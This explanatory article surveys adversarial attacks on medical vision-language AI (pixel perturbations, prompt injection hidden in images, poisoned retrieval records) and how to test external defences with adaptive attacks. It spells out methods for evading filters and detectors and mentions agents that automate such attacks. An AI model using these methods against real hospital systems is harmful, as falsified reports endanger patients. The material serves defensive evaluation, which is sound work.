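# External defences against adversarial inputs in medical vision-language AI, and how they hold up against attackers who know of them

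## How medical vision-language systems work and how their inputs are attacked

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text together and answers in text, or places both in a shared numerical space where it can compare them. In medicine, VLMs draft radiology reports, answer questions about scans and pathology slides, and search archives for similar cases. As with ordinary image classifiers, someone who alters the input in a small or hidden way can make the model report a finding that is absent or miss one that is present. One response is to retrain the model. Another is to add an external defence, which is a module that alters, screens or rejects inputs without changing the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training).

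### One chest X-ray, from scanner to report

An X-ray machine sends its image over the hospital network in DICOM, the standard format and protocol for medical images. The image goes to a picture archiving and communication system (PACS), a central server that stores scans and passes them to radiologists' screens. Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, showed that scans can be altered on the way to the PACS. In an authorised test at a working hospital, they attached a device to a CT scanner's connection, then intercepted and changed the scans. Their software added or removed whole lung tumours. This is a much coarser change than most of those discussed below, but the same route would also work for subtle ones.

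Encryption would close part of that gap. DICOM supports it but does not require it, according to the survey *Web-Based DICOM Viewers*. Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (2026) found in *Is That Really My X-Ray?* that many internet-facing DICOM services lack basic security controls. The security firm TrendAI counted 3,627 medical imaging servers directly reachable from the internet, according to The HIPAA Journal. These findings show how exposed the systems are but don't measure tampering.

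The image goes to the model from the archive or the patient record. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) described such a system in live use across a 12-hospital network. A server receives each X-ray, with basic clinical data, as soon as it is taken. Software crops the black borders and places the new image beside an earlier one in a 1024 × 1024 pixel square. An image encoder with 86 million parameters turns the square into numerical features. A language model then writes a report from those features and a short prompt, which includes the reason for the examination. The draft took a median of three seconds, and a radiologist verified and edited it. Across 11,980 readings, mean documentation time fell from 189 to 160 seconds, and peer reviewers found no change in clinical accuracy.

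The radiologist is therefore the last safeguard, though Huang and colleagues measured ordinary errors, not errors caused by attacked images. A finding missed because of an attack might not stand out, because reports also miss findings without one. In one large chest X-ray study summarised in the review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, readers found missed findings in 18.5% of ratings of AI reports and 17.8% of ratings of radiologists' own reports.

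Some systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches records from a database for each query to help the language model answer. *Medusa* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the medical version. The encoder converts the X-ray into a list of numbers, and a retriever finds the stored reports whose numbers are closest (five in the paper's experiments). The language model then receives those reports along with the image and the question.

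| Stage | What an attacker could alter | Where an external defence could sit |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition and transfer | The image on its way to the archive | A check on arrival that the file matches what the scanner sent |
| Storage | Stored pixels, text inside the image, metadata | The same check, repeated when the file leaves the archive |
| Image encoder | Pixels in the file the encoder receives | A module just before the encoder that cleans or rejects images |
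| Retrieval | Database records, or the query image that selects them | Screening of records on entry, and again after retrieval |
| Language model | The prompt, clinical notes, text carried by the image | Screening of all text before it reaches the model |
| Draft and clinician | The draft on its way to the reporting software | None on the input side; the clinician's review remains |

A module protects only against changes made before the input reaches it. For example, a filter at the entrance to an image archive does not protect against changes made to images already inside the archive.

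### Three kinds of adversarial input

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a model give a wrong output or one the attacker has chosen. In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) perturbed a brain MRI that a VLM had described as showing a possible tumour. The model then described the scan as completely normal.

In prompt injection, the attacker places text in an input, and the model treats that text as an instruction or as evidence. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann et al., 2025) reports that the text can be hidden in images, metadata or invisible characters. The study's 2024 preprint showed that a VLM could give harmful output when a medical image contained writing too faint for a human observer to notice readily.

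An attacker can leave the patient's own image untouched and instead insert a false record into the database that a RAG system searches. The record can affect an answer once the retriever fetches it. For example, it might pair a chest X-ray with a report of pulmonary oedema when the true report said viral pneumonia. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, inserted 40 records of this general kind, under 1% of each database, and task performance fell by 8.78% on average across five VLMs. The average looks modest partly because many queries never retrieved a poisoned record. On yes/no questions about one chest X-ray collection, GPT-5 scored 73% with a clean database (on a scale where guessing scores zero) and 50% on the questions for which retrieval returned a poisoned record. The two scores cover different sets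 of questions, so the gap is only a rough measure of the harm.

### How much change a budget allows

Tests of adversarial perturbations state a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change allowed to any pixel. It is usually written as a fraction of 255 brightness levels, so a budget of 8/255 is about 3% of the brightness range. Under that budget, a pixel at level 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and every pixel in the image can change by that much at once. Common budgets run from 1/255 (0.4%) to 16/255 (6.3%).

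Even the smallest attack budget can be enough to make a model fail. Fu and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, list results on pet photographs for CLIP, a widely used non-medical model that matches images with captions. Its accuracy was 87.4% on clean images. Its robust accuracy, the share of inputs still answered correctly under a stated attack, was 1.0% at a budget of 1/255.

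Larger budgets make attacks more effective but somewhat easier to notice. Ghosh and colleagues used a language model to score, from 0 to 1, how far each attack moved the reported findings. For the general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL, the score on medical images rose from 0.43 at 4/255 to 0.57 at 8/255 and 0.74 at 16/255. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the scores at the same budgets were 0.33, 0.34 and 0.48. The paper describes the perturbations as imperceptible, which seems too strong for 16/255, its standard setting. Three medical interns rated the preserved quality of the attacked images at an average of 3.5 out of 5, where 3 meant noticeable changes in a still readable image and 5 meant no visible difference.

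Testers also need to check the units in which a pixel change is measured. The medical VLM MedGemma, described in Google Research and Google DeepMind's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), rescales pixel values to run from −1 to 1. That range is two units wide, so 8/255 of the brightness range becomes 16/255 in the model's own numbers, and a tester who mixes up the scales is wrong by a factor of two. For CT, MedGemma's preprocessing maps three ranges of tissue density onto the red, green and blue channels. The range for brain is 80 Hounsfield units wide and the range for bone and lung is 2,250, so a change of 8/255 is about 2.5 Hounsfield units in the brain channel and about 71 in the bone and lung channel.

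### Why gradients work, and why attacks transfer

To train a neural network, an engineer defines a loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse, and computes its gradient, which describes how the loss would respond to a slight change in each weight. An attacker runs the same calculation but keeps the weights fixed and varies the pixels. The gradient then has one entry per pixel, which is positive if brightening the pixel raises the loss and negative if darkening it does.

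The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly moves every pixel a small step in the direction given by the sign of the loss gradient, then pulls back any pixel that has changed by more than the allowed amount. Each step is x′ = Π[x + α · sign(∇L)], where α is the step size, ∇L is the gradient and Π is the pulling back. To aim for a particular wrong answer, the attacker defines the loss by distance from that answer and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

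To see why such small steps matter, suppose the model's score were a weighted sum of n pixels, with weights of equal magnitude w. Random changes of ±ε mostly cancel, shifting the score by roughly ε·w·√n. Changes of the same size that follow the gradient's sign at every pixel add up to ε·w·n, which is √n times as much. For MedGemma's 896 × 896 pixel images, √n is 896. Real networks are not weighted sums, so this figure is only illustrative, but the comparison explains how a model can tolerate visible random noise and still fail under a perturbation no larger at any pixel.

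Computing the gradient exactly requires white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the system's parameters. An attacker with black-box access, to inputs and outputs only, can estimate a useful direction from repeated queries. *Attacking Medical Vision-Language Models with Query-Based Zero-Order Optimization* demonstrates this using the scores a medical VLM assigns to possible next words. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on models they own, without querying the target, and then uses it on the target.

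Attacks transfer between models because different models come to represent images in similar ways. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) traces much of the problem to encoders that developers train on large general datasets and then reuse, along with their weaknesses. MedGemma's encoder, for example, began as SigLIP, a general-purpose image encoder. Google tuned it on over 33 million medical image-text pairs but gave medical data only 2% of the weight in the training mix, to preserve the encoder's existing abilities. An attacker who has a copy of SigLIP therefore probably has a model closely related to MedGemma's encoder.

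Attacks transfer better to some systems than to others, however, so a low transfer rate against one system is weak evidence about another. Ghosh and colleagues computed perturbations on four versions of CLIP and tried them on six other VLMs. On chest X-rays, their misdirection score was between 0.71 and 0.80 for Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL and the medical BioMedLlama-Vision, but between 0.38 and 0.46 for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the medical MedVLM-R1. The choice of retriever also affects the success rate. With a budget of 2/255, Shang and colleagues made a medical RAG system produce false pneumonia reports for 98% of normal chest X-rays when it used one retriever and 14% when it used another.

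### The MedGemma vulnerability study

In *Adversarial vulnerability assessment of vision language models for healthcare*, Shiroshima and Takemoto (2025) tested perturbations and prompt injection on the same models and images, which few studies do. They used 18 cases of confirmed malignancy, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, pathology, endoscopy and dermatology, to attack MedGemma and three general-purpose VLMs. For the transfer attacks, they computed perturbations on OpenCLIP, BiomedCLIP and BLIP. The figures are attack success rates, the share of attacked inputs for which the model gives the output the attacker wanted.

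| Model | Prompt injection | Transferred perturbation | White-box perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma (medical) | 38% | 37% | over 80% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 48% | 6% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 44% | not tested |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 69% | 17% | not tested |

The MedGemma row is the most useful for judging a defence, because the model's figure rose from 37% to over 80% on the same cases once the attacker had its parameters. A defence tested only against transferred perturbations has therefore had the easier test. The ranking of the models also depends on the attack. Claude 4.1 Opus was the most exposed to injection but among the less exposed to transferred perturbations, so a good result against one kind of attack doesn't imply a good result against the other.

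The exact percentages are less reliable. A rate of 37% is impossible with 18 single trials, so the figures must pool several attempts per case, and repeated attempts on one image are not independent evidence. If each case counted once, the 95% interval around GPT-5's 44% would run from about 25% to 66%. An interval that wide casts doubt on any difference between GPT-5 and MedGemma under transfer, though the gap between GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet is harder to explain by chance. The published abstract gives no perturbation budget, and the sample contains no chest X-rays.

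Shiroshima and Takemoto suggest that medical training made MedGemma more resistant to injection. It may have, but their comparison cannot show that training was the cause, because they report no test of the natural control, Gemma 3, the general model on which Google built MedGemma. A model that is worse at reading text inside images would also look resistant.

### Why defend from outside, and with what

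One reason to defend a model from outside is that retraining it on attacked images takes computing power and data, and tends to lower accuracy on clean ones. Fu and Zhang describe defences that leave the parameters alone as flexible and light enough to run in real time. For many hospitals, the deciding reason is probably access, because a customer of a closed commercial model controls only its inputs and cannot retrain it. An outside module is also easy to replace when a new attack appears or the hospital changes models.

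Not every training-free method has all of these benefits. Fu and Zhang's survey includes four such methods. Three work on the model's internal features, which a closed model does not expose, and only one changes the image. Ghosh and colleagues write that clinical VLMs commonly have input-level defences already, but give no source.

External defences fall into four groups. Transformation applies a fixed operation, such as resizing, compression or added noise, to every image to try to disrupt the precise alignment of pixel changes that a perturbation depends on. Purification has the same aim but uses a learned model to reconstruct a clean version of the image, which may also remove a small lesion. Detection leaves the image unchanged but scores how likely an input is to have been altered, and rejects or flags it if the score is above a threshold. Content screening checks prompts, metadata,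 text inside images and retrieved records for planted instructions or false evidence.

The groups match the attacks only loosely. Slight blurring may disrupt a perturbation but leave an injected sentence legible, and a text screener cannot detect an attack that changes only pixel values. The poisoned records of Yang and colleagues fall under both headings because each paired a perturbed image, which caused the record to be retrieved, with a plausible false report, which misled the language model.

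## Specifying what the attacker knows and designing an adaptive test

If a vendor reports that its filter stops 95% of attacks on a report-writing VLM, the figure means little until the vendor says which attacks it tried. Weak tests use non-adaptive attacks, which the tester prepares without taking the defence into account. In an adaptive attack, the tester designs the input to beat both the model and its defence at once. Many defences that looked strong against non-adaptive attacks have failed against adaptive ones.

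### The attacker specification

Before running any test, the tester should write down the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls this statement a threat model and argues that, without one, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. For a medical system, it helps to split capabilities into the point of access, the perturbation budget and the number of tries. The threat model should also include the attacker's motive, which largely determines the other entries. The table gives three invented examples.

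| | Insurance fraud | Extortion | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | One chosen false finding in one patient's scan | Errors in enough reports to make a threat credible | Errors that harm a patient or discredit a product |
| Point of access | The patient's own files, before upload | The hospital network or image archive | The network, or a supplier's software |
| Budget | Small, since a clinician may study the image | Possibly large, if the attacker wants the damage noticed | Small, so that errors look like the model's own |
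| Tries | Few, unless several clinics accept the same file | Many | Many, over a long period |
| Knowledge | Perhaps only the product's name | Perhaps stolen software or settings | Perhaps everything, if an insider or rival has a copy |

These motives are plausible, but there is little evidence about real attackers. *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding* (Yao, He and colleagues, 2023), a study of medical image classifiers, lists rivalry between AI vendors, harm to patients and public distrust of AI diagnosis as possible motives, but gives no cases.

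The attacker's goal determines what counts as a successful attack. An attacker who will accept any wrong answer has an easier task than one who needs a particular finding. Hiding a tumour and inventing one harm patients in different ways, and a test that pools the two can conceal a serious weakness against one of them.

A pixel budget is a convenient limit, but a real attacker has no reason to respect it. Carlini and colleagues call such limits a poor match for real threats, but add that a defence that fails within them will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks. The specification shouldn't cap the attacker's computing time at a level that ordinary hardware can exceed. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a defence that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second.

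A complete claim might read, "At a budget of 4/255, an attacker can remove the finding from the draft report for at most 10% of chest X-rays with a confirmed collapsed lung, even if the attacker has the defence's code and the model's weights and submits each image ten times." Someone else can test that claim and, if it is false, show that it is.

### Grades of knowledge

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, graded attackers by what they know about a detector, and the same grades apply to filters and purifiers. A zero-knowledge attacker is unaware of the defence and attacks only the model. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of defence and how its makers trained it, but has neither the trained module nor the exact training data. A perfect-knowledge attacker also has the module's parameters.

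Knowledge of the defence is separate from access to the model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes full access to a language model, access to its output scores, and access only to its final text. An attacker could know every line of a published filter and still see only the finished reports of the closed VLM it protects. A test report should therefore state both what the attacker knows about the defence and what access they have to the model.

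Grading attackers by what they know also saves work. If a zero-knowledge attack succeeds, better-informed attackers can use it too. If a perfect-knowledge attack fails despite serious effort, a less informed attacker should also fail. The limited-knowledge test is useful when the zero-knowledge attack fails and the perfect-knowledge attack succeeds. Carlini and Wagner ran this test by training one copy of the defended model on each half of the training data and giving the attacker only one copy. For one defence on non-medical images, attacks computed on the attacker's copy fooled the other copy 98% of the time. The success rate was the same without any defence, and defeating the defence took only 4% more distortion.

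Security engineers normally assume that the attacker knows the design, a rule called Kerckhoffs' principle. A design is hard to keep secret because a supplier sells the same module to many hospitals, its staff change jobs, and many filters use published methods. It is also slow to replace once it leaks. The defender may still keep some things secret, but Carlini and colleagues require that any such secret be easy to replace and impossible to work out by querying the system. Random numbers that the defence draws afresh for each image meet both requirements. A detector's fixed threshold probably doesn't qualify if an attacker can submit slightly different images and see which ones it rejects.

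The counter-argument is that hospital attackers may have far less than full access. Someone who slips an altered scan into an archive may never see the model's output, let alone its weights. Access can make a large difference, as the gap between transferred and white-box attacks on MedGemma showed. Even Carlini and colleagues accept that a test for protecting one spam filter from outsiders will differ greatly from a test of worst-case safety in a self-driving car.

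That is a good reason to run a limited-knowledge test in addition to the full-knowledge one, but not instead of it. Anyone can download MedGemma, so someone attacking a hospital that uses it already has the model and lacks only knowledge of the defence. A full-knowledge result also stays valid if details of the defence leak, whereas a limited-knowledge result applies only while they remain secret. A zero-knowledge result is of little use in either case. Carlini and Wagner included zero-knowledge tests only to show that some detectors failed even those. They later regretted not saying so, because other researchers were citing their paper to justify testing nothing harder.

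### How adaptive testing became the standard

The demand for adaptive tests arose from repeated failures of defences for non-medical image classifiers. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors from seven papers. Six did much worse than their developers had believed when tested against a stronger attack that was not designed to evade them. One had caught 99% of simple attacks, but the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught only 81% of the stronger ones and wrongly flagged 28% of clean images. They then tailored an attack to each detector. Against these attacks, five of the ten detectors gave no added protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images.

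By 2018 more developers were testing their defences against white-box attacks, and many reported that the attacks failed. Athalye and colleagues studied nine such defences accepted at one leading conference and found that seven owed their apparent strength to obfuscated gradients. These seven hid or scrambled the gradient, so attacks that followed it failed even though small harmful perturbations still existed.

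Athalye and colleagues described three ways in which this happens. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, for example because the defence rounds pixel values, so that a tiny change in the input has either no effect or a sudden one. Stochastic gradients vary from run to run because the defence makes random choices. Vanishing or exploding gradients become too small or too large to use as the calculation passes back through many repeated steps, as in a purifier that processes an image over and over. Each problem has a remedy, and they used these remedies to beat six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly. The two defences whose claims survived both retrained the model on attacked images, so neither was an external defence.

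Two years later nearly every new defence came with an adaptive test, yet Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented all thirteen that they examined. The developers had often reused an attack designed to beat an earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. The successful attacks were consistently simpler than those the developers had tried, and used only well-known tools. The developers of twelve defences acknowledged the results, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

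Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the failure rate does not estimate how often defences fail in general. Even so, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) pointed in *AutoAdvExBench* to more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis had shown to be ineffective. Medical defences have had less of this scrutiny, though Yao and colleagues got past leading detectors on medical image classifiers with an attack designed to hide from them. This record is reason to be suspicious of a new module that has passed only its developer's own test.

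### The test, step by step

The steps below draw on the 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues and on the three studies just described. The figures come from non-medical image classifiers unless noted otherwise.

1. Attack the whole pipeline. The tester computes the attack through everything that happens to the file, including cropping, resizing and the defence itself. One defence that Carlini and Wagner tried blurs each image slightly, which undid 80% of ordinary attacks. They then treated the blur as one more layer of the network and attacked the combination. The new attack needed no more distortion than an attack on the bare model. To check the attack code, the tester switches the defence off: if the attack still fails, the code is faulty. A one-step attack that beats a many-step one is another sign of a fault.

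2. Replace or approximate steps that have no usable gradient. JPEG compression, for example, rounds values. The tester runs the real defence to get the output but uses a smooth stand-in when calculating the gradient. Call the model f and the defence g. If g changes the image only slightly, the simplest stand-in treats g as if it did nothing, so the gradient of f(g(x)) is roughly the gradient of f at the point g(x). The sign of trouble is an attack with less information doing better. Against one defended model, the developers' white-box attack left accuracy at 80%, while transferred attacks cut it to 67%. Athalye and colleagues got it down to 30% with a better stand-in. Even a sophisticated gradient calculation can flatter a defence: Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, lowered one purifier's robust accuracy from 74% to 47% by calculating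 the gradient differently.

3. Average over the defence's randomness. If the defence resizes each image by a random amount, a gradient from one run suits only that run. The tester therefore averages the gradient over n runs at each step, (1/n) Σ ∇f(tᵢ(x)), where each tᵢ is one random version of the defence. The developers of a random resizing defence reported 33% accuracy under their strongest attack and called a broader one computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried it out and reduced accuracy to zero. As a check, the tester fixes the random choice at one value, and the attack should then succeed easily. If doubling the number of steps still raises the success rate, the tester stopped too early.

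4. Include the detector's score in the objective. An attack on a detector has to fool the model and keep the detector's score below its threshold, so the tester adds a penalty for detection to the loss. The form of the penalty matters a great deal. Carlini and Wagner's first attempt against one randomised detector failed, with 60% of the altered images still caught. They traced the failure to a badly scaled objective, rewrote it and succeeded 98% of the time. A test is suspect if images that score well on the attack's objective still fail as attacks. This could easily happen with a report-writing VLM, where the objective is often the probability of one exact sentence. The model can state the same false finding in other words, so the tester should judge success by the finding.

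5. Add black-box and transfer attacks. These need no gradient from the defended system, so they can expose a defence that merely hides it. For transfer, the best source is a model as close as possible to the target, such as the same model without the defence. If these attacks succeed on images where the white-box attack failed, the white-box attack needs repair. The same is true if random noise within the budget finds errors that it missed. The tester should count an image as safe only if it survives every attack. If two attacks each fool 50 images out of 100 and 20 of those are the same images, the attacker can succeed on 80.

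6. Raise the budget until the defence fails. At a budget of 128/255, an attacker can turn any picture into uniform grey, so no defence can do better than guessing. With no limit at all, the attacker could replace a normal X-ray with a genuine one showing disease, which would also get past a detector. A success rate that falls as the budget grows, or never approaches 100%, means the attack is not working properly. In *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023), Carlini examined a defence whose developers claimed that attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time at a budget twice the full range of pixel values. His own attack reduced its accuracy to zero at a quarter of the range.

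7. Run clean inputs through the defence as a control. A module that rejects every image has an attack success rate of zero and no clinical value. One detector that Carlini and Wagner tested on colour photographs had to flag 40% of clean images to catch 70% of attacked ones. *APEX* (2026), a study of defences for AI agents, reports a similar effect: one commercial product became more cautious under adaptive attack and blocked legitimate tasks along with the attacks. If the measured protection improves only as clean inputs fail more often, the test is mostly measuring lost service. The attack needs a control too, and the tester can get one by running it against a defence that other researchers have already broken.

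Hospitals that use a closed commercial VLM cannot run the gradient-based steps on it, but they can place the same defence in front of an open model such as MedGemma and run the full test there. They can then try the resulting images and some black-box attacks on the real system. The open-model test shows whether the defence itself has a weakness. Testing the real system gives an estimate of its vulnerability, though probably one that is too low.

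Carlini and colleagues warn that a useless defence could satisfy their whole checklist. Passing these checks shows that the tester made a competent attempt to break the defence, but a different attack may still succeed. The choice of tester therefore matters, because a vendor's staff have little incentive to keep trying after their first attack fails.

### Counting repeated submissions

A randomised defence gives an attacker a new chance each time the same image is submitted. If the defence fails on 20% of tries, an attacker who tries ten times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. With a failure rate of 1% per try, the attacker would succeed at least once about 10% of the time in ten tries, and about 63% of the time in a hundred.

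The calculation assumes that the defence makes fresh random choices each time and that every image has the same 20% chance of getting through. The average would also be 20% if one attacked image in five always got through and the rest never did, but then ten tries would succeed no more often than one. Testers should therefore run each attacked image many times and report the rate for each image. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) recommends at least 50 random runs, and reports that earlier tests of diffusion purifiers overstated their robustness partly because they purified each image only once.

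The scoring rule must match the attacker's situation. Athalye and colleagues counted some attacks as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten. This strict standard suits an attacker who has one chance and needs it to work. A defence that fails independently on 20% of tries would look almost perfect by that standard, because the chance of ten failures in a row is about one in ten million. For an attacker who can resubmit the image and needs only one false report, the relevant figure is the 89% chance of at least one failure in ten tries.

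Some defences run the random step several times and take a majority vote. With a 20% failure rate per run, a vote over eleven runs fails about 1.2% of the time, so an attacker who submits ten times has about an 11% chance of succeeding at least once. But voting helps only while the failure rate per run is below half. If an adaptive attacker pushes it above half, voting makes the wrong answer more likely. Talluri cites work in which majority voting failed to protect diffusion purifiers against this kind of image attack.

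The number of attempts an attacker gets depends on the hospital's workflow. A scanner normally sends an image once, and a second copy in the archive may attract attention. A web portal that accepts outside scans could allow far more attempts. Limiting and logging near-identical submissions is therefore part of the defence, and the specification should state the limit.

### What AI agents can test on their own

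Adaptive testing takes expert time, and Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that nobody could automate it. AI agents have since automated part of it. The *AutoAdvExBench* benchmark gives an agent the code of an image defence and 1,000 non-medical images to alter within a fixed limit. It includes 51 defences in their original research code and 24 rewritten as teaching exercises. A defence counts as broken if accuracy on the altered images is less than half the accuracy on the originals.

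In the final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that their best combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the research defences. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% and 30%. Much of the difficulty was ordinary software work. In the earlier version, the strongest agent got 31 of the 51 research defences running in the required form, obtained gradients for 22 and broke 11. No agent broke any of the 16 written for an outdated software library. Model fees were $0.51 to $3.74 per defence. Much stronger agents have appeared since, so 37% is best read as a minimum.

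Later work moved from applying known attacks to writing new ones. In *Claudini* (2026), agents started with a library of more than 30 existing methods and developed new algorithms for attacking language models. Against an OpenAI model that screens text for unsafe content, their best algorithm succeeded on 80% of test queries, compared with 48% for the best earlier method. Against a Meta model trained to resist prompt injection, their best algorithm succeeded every time, compared with 82% for the best earlier method. Most of the gains came from recombining and tuning known ideas, and the agents did far worse without the library. *Claudini* proposes this kind of automated search as the minimum standard for testing any defence.

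Results for prompt injection show why it should be only a minimum. *AutoDojo* (2026) automates adaptive attacks on defences for AI agents. Five of the ten defences it covers had withstood fixed attacks, but four of those five failed against the adaptive ones. But when the *APEX* team ran the same tool with a different underlying model, it did little better than the original attacks, so they left that setting out of their results. Human testers are still useful too. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, people found successful attacks in every scenario they tried.

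None of these automated tests used a medical VLM. A hospital or vendor with access to a module's code can still use an agent as a low-effort first check, because one successful attack within the stated specification disproves a claim of robustness. If the agent fails, the tester needs to find out whether it ever had a working attack. In *AutoAdvExBench*, for example, the agents that got stuck on old software never tested the defences they failed to break.

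## Transforming the image before the model sees it

The simplest external defences transform every image in the same way to disrupt any perturbation in it. How well this works depends on the kind of perturbation and, even more, on whether the attacker expected the transformation.

### Five transformations

Random resizing and padding shifts pixels away from the positions the attacker expected. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) enlarged photographs 299 pixels square to a random size of up to 330 pixels and placed each at a random position on a black square of 331 pixels, giving 12,528 possible versions of every image. The defence only slightly reduced the accuracy of the non-medical classifiers they tested, which still correctly classified 97.3% to 99.3% of the photographs that all of them had classified correctly without it.

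The protection varied with the attack, even though none of the attackers in this first test knew about the defence. Two many-step attacks reduced one classifier's accuracy to zero, and random resizing restored it to 97–98%. A cruder one-step attack with a budget of 10/255 left accuracy at 33% without the defence and only 52% with it. Xie and colleagues attribute this difference to many-step attacks fitting one network too closely. A further reason may be that both many-step attacks search for the smallest change that causes an error. They stop just past the point where the answer flips, so almost any disturbance flips it back. An attack that uses its whole budget can push the image well past that point, so resizing is less likely to undo it.

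Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel to fewer brightness levels. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, reasoned that images can take far more values than a classifier needs, and that attackers can exploit the excess. Rounding merges many slightly different images into one.

Rounding an 8-bit image to 4 bits leaves 16 levels spaced 17 apart. A pixel with a value of 120 becomes 119, as does any pixel from 111 to 127. With a budget of 8/255, an attacker can move that pixel anywhere from 112 to 128. Darkening it to 112 achieves nothing, because the model still receives 119. Brightening it to 128 makes it round to 136, so the defence turns the attacker's change of 8 into a change of 17 in what the model receives.

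Rounding erases some changes and enlarges others, a risk that the review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) also mentions. If pixel values are evenly spread, shifting them all by 8 before 4-bit rounding pushes 8 pixels in every 17 across a boundary and changes each of those by 17, so the average change is still 8. For a model that only added up weighted pixels, rounding would give no protection on average. It should work best on images such as scanned digits, where nearly every pixel is close to pure black or white, but X-rays contain many intermediate greys. Rounding also removes real detail. In MedGemma's bone and lung channel for CT, neighbouring 4-bit levels would be 150 Hounsfield units apart.

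Smoothing replaces each pixel with a summary of its neighbourhood. If an attacker raises the middle pixel of a uniform 3 × 3 patch from 120 to 250, an averaging filter changes it to 134, while a median filter, which takes the middle value, restores it to 120. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), Xu and colleagues found median filtering more effective than averaging filters. They also found smoothing effective against attacks that alter a few pixels heavily, and bit-depth reduction better suited to small changes across the whole image.

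Averaging can cancel small changes too if they shift the values of neighbouring pixels in opposite directions, but it does almost nothing to a change that brightens a wide area evenly. This matters for medical VLMs because *Attacking Medical Vision-Language Models with Query-Based Zero-Order Optimization* uses low-frequency perturbations, which vary gradually across the image and can resemble ordinary processing artefacts.

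JPEG compression also removes fine changes better than broad ones. It splits the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, represents each block as a mixture of 64 patterns from flat to finely chequered, and rounds the strength of each pattern. It rounds the fine patterns most coarsely because people notice them least. With the standard brightness table at quality 50, compression completely removes a chequerboard of ±4 levels added to a flat block but fully preserves a 4-level brightening of the whole block.

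ComDefend is a learned compressor. One neural network reduces the image to a compact code and a second rebuilds the image from it. The pair is trained to keep the content and discard fine noise, which makes ComDefend similar to purification. A learned compressor can be fitted more closely than JPEG to the images it was built for, but it may also discard details that were rare in its training data. Shang and colleagues, whose results follow, do not mention retraining ComDefend on X-rays.

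### Medusa and its defence table

Shang and colleagues tested three of these transformations and the diffusion purifier DiffPure on images entering a medical RAG system. They started with 100 chest X-rays that the system had described as normal, and used their transfer attack, Medusa, to try to make it report pneumonia instead. The database held 1,000 pneumonia reports and 1,000 normal ones. They tried three medical retrievers (PMC-CLIP, MONET and BiomedCLIP) and two VLMs, the medical LLaVA-Med and the general-purpose LLaVA.

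Medusa computes its perturbation on image-text models other than the target retriever. The perturbation moves a normal X-ray closer to pneumonia reports than to its own report in the numerical space those models share for images and text. If it also works on the target retriever, the retriever fetches pneumonia reports for the VLM to use as evidence.

A language model, DeepSeek, judged whether each finished report indicated pneumonia. It agreed with the majority verdict of three annotators with medical expertise on 96.6% of the 500 system reports they labelled. The published accuracy figures imply that it misclassified about 2% of normal reports as indicating pneumonia, so its errors cannot explain much of the results that follow.

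The table gives attack success rates for the pneumonia task. ENS and SVRE are older attacks that Shang and colleagues adapted for comparison. The undefended column lists the rates for PMC-CLIP, MONET and BiomedCLIP, in that order, at a budget of 8/255.

| Attack and VLM | No defence, by retriever | Random resizing | Bit reduction | ComDefend | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medusa, LLaVA-Med | 98%, 63%, 66% | 52% | 55% | 57% | 43% |
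| Medusa, LLaVA | 90%, 62%, 57% | 51% | 51% | 44% | 39% |
| ENS, LLaVA-Med | 96%, 2%, 31% | 20% | 29% | 31% | 19% |
| ENS, LLaVA | 84%, 2%, 26% | 17% | 22% | 25% | 18% |
| SVRE, LLaVA-Med | 93%, 2%, 27% | 21% | 24% | 22% | 17% |
| SVRE, LLaVA | 90%, 5%, 24% | 21% | 21% | 19% | 14% |

Neither the paper nor its appendix gives the retriever or budget used for the defended figures, so it is impossible to tell how much each defence achieved. Medusa's 57% under ComDefend is 41 points below its undefended result with PMC-CLIP at 8/255, but only 6 points below its undefended result with MONET.

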